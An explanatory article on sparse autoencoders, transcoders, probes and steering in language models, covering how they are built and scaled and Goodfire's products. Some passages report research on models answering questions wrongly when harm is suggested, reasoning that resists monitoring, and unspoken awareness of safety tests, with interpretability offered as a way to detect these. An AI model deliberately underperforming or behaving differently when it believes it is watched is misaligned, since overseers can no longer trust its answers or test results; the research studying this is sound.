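# Sparse autoencoders and other feature-based tools at interpretability companies and AI labs

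## What are features, and why look for them inside a model?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger AI model to break that activity into pieces that people can label and adjust. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the computations inside it. Developers design the process that trains a language model, but they don't write its abilities by hand. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that in almost all cases developers don't understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. When that review appeared, sparse autoencoders and their close relatives were the most popular way to take a model apart without deciding beforehand what to look for. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire, a company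 that specialises in interpretability, all built them.

### What happens to a prompt

Suppose a language model gets the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first splits the text into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, then transforms those lists step by step to predict the next token. Any number or list of numbers that it computes along the way is an activation. Activations change with the prompt, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training.

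The transformations happen in a sequence of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each layer has an attention part and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") part. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts communicate. Every token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each part reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream itself does no processing, so whatever one layer writes stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

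Attention moves information between tokens. The word "is" doesn't suggest Paris by itself, so attention has to carry what the model has worked out at "capital" and "France" into the stream at "is". The MLP works on one token at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. A neuron reads the stream and computes a single number, its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how the neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the stream. A neuron whose fixed list favours the word "Paris" might fire strongly at "is". After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token, and "Paris" should score near the top.

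A list of numbers is also an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Researchers have long found that directions in such spaces can line up with concepts, meaning properties that a person can name, such as "French text" or "deception". The classic example uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

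The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. It holds that models represent each concept as an arrow in a particular direction, which is longer when the concept is more strongly present, and represent several concepts at once by adding their arrows. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all do. The weak version has a good deal of support, but some models are counterexamples to the strong one.

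### Why single neurons looked unreadable

If concepts are directions, researchers need to find which ones. The individual coordinates of the residual stream don't help, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Neurons are more promising because each neuron's activation passes separately through a nonlinear function, which sets the neuron's own direction apart from an arbitrary one. Early work on image models found neurons with recognisable roles, such as detecting curves.

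Many other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron is active tells researchers little about what the model is doing. The problem was also widespread, at least by the measures of the time. The median neuron in that small model scored 0 out of 14 on the team's rubric for readability. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, reports that an OpenAI project of the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

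Polysemantic neurons were the main reason researchers moved away from neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two more: the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from one layer to the next, and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

### The superposition hypothesis

The most influential explanation for why training produces polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in full. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then takes part in representing many concepts, so it looks polysemantic when studied alone.

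A space with *n* dimensions has room for at most *n* directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another. Ordinary space has room for three, like the edges that meet in the corner of a room. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. Two directions picked at random in a space of 10,000 dimensions will usually be within about one degree of perpendicular, so a model with a wide residual stream has an enormous number of directions available that barely interfere with one another.

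Concepts that share dimensions interfere a little, so when one is present, the others look slightly present too. Sparsity limits this interference, because any given concept is absent from most text. For example, suppose two quantities, A and B, share one stored number, which A pushes up and B pushes down. If A is 0.8 and B is 0, the stored number is 0.8. Reading it in A's direction gives 0.8, which is right. Reading it in B's direction gives −0.8, which a rectifier (ReLU), a function that turns negative numbers into zero, corrects to 0. But if A is 0.8 and B is 0.5, the stored number is 0.3, and both readings are wrong. Sharing therefore causes few errors as long as A and B seldom occur together.

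Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements on their own. They trained networks to compress a set of artificial quantities into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five quantities that were nearly always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the quantities were mostly zero, it stored extra ones along directions that were no longer perpendicular. In slightly larger networks, superposition first appeared as pairs of quantities stored in exactly opposite directions, as in the example of A and B. Networks without the rectifier never stored extra quantities. The experiment shows that superposition can happen in toy networks trained on synthetic data, but the researchers call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

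Superposition is one explanation for the observation that neurons are polysemantic. People often conflate the two, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses the difference. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. A model has a single neuron that can only be on or off, and it faces four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated situations, even though no features overlap. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation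 even for the famous image-model examples. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as the learned units that were meant to replace them.

### Dictionaries, probes and steering

In 2023, however, superposition was the leading account, and it suggested a remedy. If a model stores many concepts along overlapping directions, and only a few are present at a time, a second network might be able to learn those directions. Older statistical methods such as principal component analysis could not do this, because they never return more directions than the space has dimensions.

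A sparse autoencoder takes an activation from one place in the model, such as the output of a particular layer, and turns it into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then approximately rebuilds the original activation from the nonzero numbers. Each number in the list belongs to a feature, which has a fixed direction. The number is the feature's activation, meaning how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt total. The whole set of features for one place in the model is called a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and made dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. Recovering thousands of values from 512 numbers is possible only on the assumption that nearly all of the values are zero. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares the size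 of the dictionary to a knob for resolution, since a larger dictionary gives a finer picture of the model. The rebuilt activation is never quite the same as the original, and a person who looks only at features can't see anything the dictionary misses.

A feature is a direction that the autoencoder learns, without any labels, because it helps rebuild activations from only a few features at a time. A person, or another language model, then looks at the passages where the feature is most active and proposes a label. If the passages are all in French, the label might be "French text". This is a hypothesis about which concept the feature represents, and it may be wrong. The feature might stay inactive on French poetry, or respond to English menus full of French dishes. Bricken and colleagues asked that a label explain when the feature is active across varied text, and that changing the feature's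 activation affect the rest of the model in a way that fits the label. The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three without committing to one, and some researchers now call the learned unit a "latent" to avoid confusion.

To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, records the model's activations on both, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier consists of one direction and a threshold. A probe takes little compute to train and lets the researcher target a specific concept, but it needs labelled examples, and it learns whatever separates them. If all the deceptive examples happen to be emails and the honest ones essays, the probe may detect emails instead of deception. Sharkey and colleagues describe probing as the opposite of using a dictionary, because researchers start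 with a role and search for the part of the network that plays it, rather than finding the parts first and then asking what each does.

Probes and features are used to read a model's activations, while steering changes them. An engineer adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the residual stream, or subtracts it, while the model runs, and observes how the output changes. The direction can come from a feature, a probe or a neuron, or from the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Steering is a way to control a model and also to test whether a direction affects its output, since a direction can track a concept well without influencing what the model does.

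### What people want the tools for

Researchers and companies have tried to use features for four purposes. The first is steering, such as making a model more candid or less inclined to refuse harmless requests. The alternatives are a well-written prompt and steering directions from simpler sources. The second is detecting a behaviour that has already been described, such as help with a cyberattack. An activation monitor does this by reading the model's activations as it runs and raising an alarm. The obvious alternatives are a linear probe or a second model that reads the text.

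Discovering a behaviour that nobody has described is harder. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model, but doesn't know what, has no labelled examples with which to train a probe. A dictionary seems to have its clearest advantage here, because it provides thousands of candidate labels that no one had to think of in advance. The last use is shaping training. Developers would look at features to see what a dataset will teach a model, or adjust them so that the model learns one lesson and not another.

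All four matter more because people cannot learn everything they need to know from a model's answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. A user who saw only the wrong answers could not have known whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it and still answered incorrectly. The researchers traced the errors to one feature connected with refusal, and steering against that feature raised accuracy to 93%.

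Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading this chain of thought has been a convenient way to check on them. This works only if the model writes down the important steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives two reasons to expect it to work less well in future. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

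A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere, and its output may not show that it recognised the test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs of this unspoken evaluation awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They did this by training language models to translate activations into prose, without a sparse autoencoder.

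There are good reasons to look inside models, but they don't yet justify using dictionaries. A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, and someone then has to label it and check the labels. A probe needs only labelled examples, and neurons are already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do, though neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Nanda's Google DeepMind team turned away from full reverse-engineering. It cites as one reason a study of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Researchers compare a new tool with a simpler method, called a baseline, that it has to beat. For each of the four uses, the question is when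 a dictionary of features does better than a baseline.

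## How is a sparse autoencoder built, labelled and scaled up?

To build a dictionary, researchers collect activations from the model, shuffle them, train the autoencoder to rebuild them, label its features and test the result. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, goes through all five steps for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Goodfire deliberately kept its method conservative, so it is a good starting point for understanding more elaborate ones.

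### Collecting and shuffling activations

A dictionary usually covers one location in a model, so the developer first chooses that location. Goodfire chose the residual stream at layer 19, a little past the middle of the model. Its researchers ran text through the model and saved the residual stream there at every token.

They then shuffled the saved activations so that each small training batch would contain a mixture from different conversations. Neighbouring tokens come from the same conversation, so their activations tend to be similar. Without shuffling, one batch might contain only a discussion of car insurance and the next only Python code.

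The training text limits which features the autoencoder can find. Goodfire used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Training on web pages instead produced interesting features that were less useful for chat. The researchers suspect this is because web pages lack the special tokens that a chat model uses to mark things such as the start of a reply. Many features that influence the style of a reply may be active mainly on those tokens.

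Mixing chat data with web text made the features more varied, but more of them were very rarely active or "dead" (never active), and fewer were good for steering. Goodfire guesses that there were too few examples of each feature, because the data had become more varied but not larger.

### Training the encoder and decoder

The encoder computes h, the list of feature activations, from the model's activation x:

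h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of numbers with one row per feature. To get a feature's activation, the encoder multiplies each number in x by the corresponding number in that feature's row, adds up the products, and adds the feature's constant from b_enc. ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero. If the constant is negative, the feature stays at zero unless the sum of the products is large enough to outweigh it.

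The decoder rebuilds the activation from h:

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

W_dec is a second table, and each of its columns is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching number in h, adds up the results, then adds a constant list of numbers, b_dec.

Training adjusts both tables and both sets of constants to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = ||x − x̂||² + β||h||₁

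The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one, x̂. The second is the L1 penalty, which is β times the sum of the feature activations. Activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second, so training pushes most feature activations to zero. A larger β leaves fewer features active and makes x̂ less accurate.

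Halving every activation in h and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty in this loss without changing x̂ or making h any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's follow-up on a commercial model, instead multiplied each activation by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty.

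### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

Researchers measure sparsity with L0, the mean number of features active on a token. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) reports an L0 of 91 for the 8B model and 121 for the 70B model. A full account of a single token in the 70B model would therefore require reading about 121 labels.

A low L0 is of little use if x̂ has lost what the model needs. To check this, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define the "loss recovered" as

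1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss" now means the language model's own prediction error, and "with zeros" means that a list of zeros replaces x. Suppose the normal loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 10, and the loss with x̂ is 2.4. The loss recovered is then 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%.

High scores on this scale can be misleading. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary on OpenAI's GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when GPT-4 ran on the rebuilt activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The score is high because the baseline, replacing the residual stream with zeros, does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

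Neither L0 nor loss recovered measures whether people can understand the features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would track the quality of a dictionary and found nothing satisfactory. Two years later, there was still no consensus on a reliable metric, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its largest set of dictionaries.

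### How the loss can merge two concepts

Even a dictionary that rebuilds activations perfectly can misrepresent the model. Suppose a model represents "red" along the direction (1, 0) and "triangle" along (0, 1), and that its activation at some token is x = (0.9, 1.2). Suppose the dictionary has features for both directions and a third feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), which lies between them and also has length 1. Two different codes rebuild x exactly:

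- h = (0.9, 1.2, 0) gives 0.9 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 1.2).
- h = (0, 0, 1.5) gives 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2).

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty differs. It is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 with separate features and 1.5 with the combined feature. Training therefore favours a single "red triangle" feature, even if the model stores colour and shape separately and uses them for different purposes. A penalty on the number of active features would also favour it, because it replaces two features with one.

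In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition and describe two other distortions with the same cause. One is feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks up into specific ones. A dictionary might have features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, although the model may well use the general category.

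In feature absorption, a general feature remains in the dictionary but is inactive on some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. With 300 features, one feature was active on female words in general, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 features, a similar feature was no longer active on "Lily", because a separate feature was active on that name and training favours activating one feature over activating both. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector, because the examples people use to label the feature don't include the cases it misses.

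### What the newer designs fix

The L1 penalty also makes the activations too small, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose the correct activation for a feature is 1 and β is 1. If the activation is f, the loss is (1 − f)² for the reconstruction error plus f for the penalty. This total is lowest at f = ½, so training produces an activation half the correct size, even though f = 1 would give a perfect reconstruction.

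The Gated autoencoder addresses shrinkage by having the encoder calculate separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. The penalty applies only to the first calculation. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as the standard design for a similar fidelity. Each training update takes up to 50% more compute.

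Gao and colleagues used a simpler method, TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for the L1 penalty, which shrinks activations, and lets the developer set L0 directly instead of searching for the right β. TopK also removes weak activations that don't fit the feature's main pattern. However, it gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how much meaning the token carries. Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some tokens can have more features than others.

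JumpReLU addresses a problem with ReLU, which keeps the small positive numbers that the encoder often produces for features that shouldn't be active. Lowering a feature's constant would remove these false activations but also reduce the correct ones. If the constant falls by 0.5, a false 0.3 becomes 0, but a correct 0.8 becomes 0.3. JumpReLU instead gives each feature a threshold, sets anything below it to zero and leaves anything above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the 0.3 becomes 0 and the 0.8 stays at 0.8.

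In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. This number changes in jumps, so a tiny change to a threshold usually alters nothing and provides no signal for which way to move the threshold during training. The researchers therefore used the values close to each threshold to estimate the average effect of moving it. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU rebuilt activations more faithfully than Gated autoencoders with the same L0, and at least as well as TopK.

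TopK and JumpReLU both tend to produce a few features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these are harder to interpret. In one JumpReLU dictionary with 131,000 features, there were fewer than 80 of them (under 0.06%). Goodfire stayed with plain ReLU for Llama 3 partly because of concern about such features. McDougall and colleagues later eliminated them by adding a penalty on features that are active too often.

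None of these three designs prevents the "red triangle" problem, because it comes from rewarding sparsity in any form. The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, was an attempt to address it. Its features have a fixed order, and it learns to rebuild the activation several times, for example using only the first thousand features, then only the first ten thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors from each reconstruction. Early features have to be general to do well in a small dictionary, while later ones can specialise.

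In the example above, suppose the first two features had to reconstruct every activation without the others, including activations where only "red" or only "triangle" is present. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can do this, and when both are active, adding a combined feature would not improve the reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and composition than standard dictionaries, but reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka features can still be redundant, composed or hard to interpret, and that a second training run may not produce the same ones.

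### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one place in the model, but not how the model computed them. Suppose researchers have one dictionary for an MLP's input and another for its output. They may find that an input feature for Polish surnames helped activate some output feature on a certain prompt. But because the MLP is nonlinear, the connection might not hold on the next prompt, and it might or might not hold for English surnames.

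*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) proposed replacing the MLP with a transcoder, which has the same encoder-decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder but reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Its features therefore represent steps in the computation. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between features in two transcoders is linear, so they can calculate how much the earlier feature contributes to the later one instead of estimating it prompt by prompt.

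McDougall and colleagues trained "skip" transcoders, which also have a direct linear path from input to output. This path handles whatever the MLP only rescales or rotates, so the features can mainly represent the MLP's nonlinear computation. The skip path improved reconstruction at the same L0.

Each transcoder described so far imitates one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts contributions to the output of that MLP and all later ones, which helps when a model builds up a concept gradually over several layers. This shortens the description of a computation, which needs fewer features and connections. Cross-layer transcoders take much more compute to train, and many researchers still use the single-layer kind. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines the Qwen-3 models with single-layer transcoders of 163,840 features each.

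### Writing the labels and scoring them

A dictionary can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand, so developers use a language model to label them. For each feature, Goodfire collected passages in which it was active and asked Claude what they had in common. The passages came from the whole range of activation levels, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature's meaning seem clearer than it is.

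To score a label, Goodfire showed a language model the label and two passages, one that activated the feature and one that didn't. The score is the share of pairs for which the model picked the passage that activated the feature, so random guessing would score 50%. Polysemantic features also score somewhat lower, since no short label covers all their examples.

Distractors from random text make the test fairly easy. For a feature that responds to French cooking, even a label as vague as "food" would be enough to reject a passage about tax law. Goodfire therefore added a harder test. For each feature, it found the ten others with the most similar labels, drew distractors from them, and asked a language model to pick the right passage out of four. The distractors for "French cooking" might come from features for Italian cooking or French wine.

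For some of their features, Templeton and colleagues instead asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a label matched the text on which the feature was active. A 3 meant that the feature cleanly identified the text. McDougall and colleagues used a sorting test like Goodfire's on Gemma 3 and found that frequently active features are slightly harder to label.

One known weakness of these methods is that labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues give an example from earlier OpenAI work, in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label "stop" got a high score. The label covered every case in which the feature was active, and the scoring hardly penalized it for all the other uses of "stop" in which the feature wasn't active. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries because their features are more specific. Neuronpedia, a public website for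 browsing features, lists one feature of Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary under the machine-written label "Numbers and references", which could mean footnotes, phone numbers or Bible verses.

The other weakness is that labels are based on where a feature is active, not on what it does. Goodfire found that this fails for many of the most influential features, which are often active on special tokens, punctuation, or turning points in a reply. Suppose a feature is active on the marker that opens the model's turn whenever the reply should be cheerful. Claude would be shown a list of identical markers and would label the feature as being about the marker. Goodfire suggested that a labelling system could adjust each feature and check how the output changes. Goodfire also experimented with refining labels over several rounds, which improved the scores substantially.

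### From 512 neurons to a trillion parameters

In their 2023 work on a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues noticed that training on more data gave sharper features, and that some features stopped activating during training. To revive these features, they reset them to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly. Nobody knew at the time whether the method would work on a model that people used.

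Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They chose the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, and the autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features had clear and fairly abstract meanings. One was active on both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text data.

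The compute needed grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so doubling both takes four times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller dictionaries to find the best balance between the two, and found that the loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased. But the share of dead features rose from about 2% in the smallest of their three main dictionaries to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, where only about 12 million of the 34 million features were in use.

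Gao and colleagues largely solved this within weeks. They initialized each feature's encoder row to match its decoder column, and they added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Up to 90% of features died in their tests without such measures, but only 7% died when they used them to train a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

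Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers far more places in each model. It provides dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has transcoders, as well as autoencoders at three places with about 16,000 or 256,000 features. Four selected layers in each model have residual stream dictionaries of up to a million features. The target L0 ranges from 10 to 150. Endigest, an automated summary of DeepMind's announcement, reports a total of about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters, dozens of times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

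Tools that cover several layers at once take the most compute to build. Each layer's features need a separate direction for every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the compute needed by skipping calculations for inactive features and by starting from dictionaries they had already trained on single layers. Even so, they made cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. The team noted in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it was by then putting less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders.

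Goodfire has concentrated on larger open models. In April 2025 it released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and described them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. It trained one on a general reasoning dataset and the other on mathematics problems, both using activations from layer 37. R1 is too large for most researchers to run, so Goodfire also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most.

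These dictionaries are small for such a large model. According to the configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the mathematics dictionary has 28,672 features (7,168 inputs times an expansion factor of 4), with 128 active at a time. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had more than a thousand times as many features. A dictionary for mathematics alone has less to cover than one for all text, but Gao and colleagues' finding about model size suggests that this one leaves out a lot. Goodfire wrote that sparse autoencoders have known limitations and don't solve the overall problem of understanding a model's mechanisms.

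Collecting activations from a very large model is a considerable engineering problem in itself. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) explains how the company did it for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. This would take about a year at 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed.

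Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models efficiently for many users at once. They prepared all the text in advance so that the model only had to read it, which is much faster than generating new text because the model can process many tokens in parallel. SGLang gets its speed by joining tokens from unrelated documents and cutting long documents into chunks, so the engineers had to record which token each activation belonged to.

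Kimi K2 Thinking also has to be split across eight GPUs, each of which computes only part of every result. The engineers copied the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their parts. They put the copy in spare GPU memory, and a separate process moved it to disk so that saving it never delayed the model. Eight GPUs could then process 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such groups finished the job in six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. The compressed activations from this single layer filled about 33 terabytes, or roughly 11 kilobytes per token. Goodfire trained an autoencoder on them and used it to steer the model's reasoning as it ran, but did not publish the size of the dictionary or any measure of its fidelity.

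### What a larger dictionary doesn't fix

With enough hardware, people can build dictionaries for the largest open models. A larger dictionary rebuilds activations more accurately and can include rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that how often a concept appears in text largely determines how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. This is a drawback for safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be very rare in the training text.

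However, Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represented something new. The rest were more specific versions of features the smaller one already had. Splitting, absorption and composition all tend to get worse as a standard dictionary grows, because with more features there are more ways to reduce the sparsity penalty. Performance on practical tasks often falls even as the loss improves. Matryoshka dictionaries mostly hold steady or improve with size, which is the best evidence that part of the problem comes from the training objective rather than the whole approach.

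Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case that shows why the loss is a poor guide. A dictionary with unlimited features and only one active at a time could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each. It would list the model's activations without explaining them.

Some of the error may also remain however large the dictionary becomes. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to their results, the fit was much better if they assumed that the error would never reach zero. One possible reason they give is that activations contain structure other than sparse directions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) examines curved arrangements, which may be an example, since each feature is a straight line and captures only part of a curve.

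Finally, a dictionary for one layer can't represent what the model adds in others. When Goodfire adjusted features from layer 19 of Llama 3, some worked reliably and others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Its researchers suspect that the model builds up some concepts over several layers. If so, even a larger dictionary at layer 19 would contain only part of such a concept, because later layers add the rest.

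## Which companies sell model understanding, and how much can outsiders check?

Goodfire was founded to make a business of explaining AI models. It wasn't clear that this would work, because the large labs have their own interpretability teams and open-source groups such as EleutherAI give their tools away. In December 2023, Eric Ho, the founder of the recruiting company RippleMatch, argued on LessWrong that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits and bring new sources of money into AI safety. Six months later he started Goodfire with Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's founding engineer, and Tom McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. This history comes from a 2025 profile of Goodfire by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture-capital firm. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to a stated mission as well as to its shareholders.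 It raised its first $7 million in August 2024, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners.

### From a chat window to a paid API

Goodfire's first product, in September 2024, was a chat window for Llama 3 8B in which users could see and adjust features from the layer-19 dictionary described in the previous section. The interface had to select the relevant features because scrolling through the whole dictionary would be impractical for a change as small as the tone of one reply.

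Goodfire did this with a method called attribution. It took the model's score for the token it chose, subtracted the average score of all possible tokens, and calculated how much a small change in each feature would raise or lower the result. Subtracting the average screens out features that raise every token's score equally. Goodfire then added up each feature's effects over all positions in the conversation and showed the user the features with the largest totals.

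To let users change a feature, Goodfire wrote the model's activation as

x = W_dec h + b_dec + ε

where ε is whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. When the user moved a feature, the program edited its entry in h, left ε alone, and passed the new total to the remaining layers. Everything the dictionary had missed therefore stayed as it was. Users could set a feature anywhere between the highest activation on record for it and the negative of that number. The encoder never produces negative activations, but a negative setting lets the user block a feature. Goodfire removed many harmful features from the public version and invited safety researchers to ask for them.

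Ember followed in December 2024. It was an API that let customers' programs send text to Goodfire's servers and read or adjust features there. It covered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. A developer could search for features by label, or describe a behaviour and have a function called AutoSteer choose the features and settings. With "contrastive search", the developer supplied two sets of chats, one showing a behaviour and one not, and got back the features that best distinguished them.

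Features could also trigger other actions. In one of Goodfire's examples, a program watched a feature labelled "References to the Coca-Cola brand". When the feature's activation passed a threshold, the program stopped the model mid-reply, looked up information about a brand partnership, added it to the prompt and let the model continue. Another example sorted tweets by adding up the activations of several sarcasm features. The sarcasm example is more persuasive, because a plain text search can already find the word "Coca-Cola".

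According to Contrary Research, Ember cost $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute per organisation. A customer who ran the larger model continuously at that limit would have paid about $50,000 a year, which is little revenue from a heavy user for a service that required so much engineering. The early users were the Japanese internet company Rakuten; Haize Labs, which stress-tests models; and Apollo Research, which tests them for deceptive behaviour.

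In May 2025 Goodfire added Paint with Ember, which applied the same idea to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo. The tool divided the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and offered 10,240 features, such as one for the Bitcoin logo. Users painted a feature onto the patches where they wanted it.

### New money and the end of the SAE API

In April 2025 Menlo Ventures led a $50 million investment in Goodfire that valued the company at $200 million. Anthropic also invested, and Contrary Research describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

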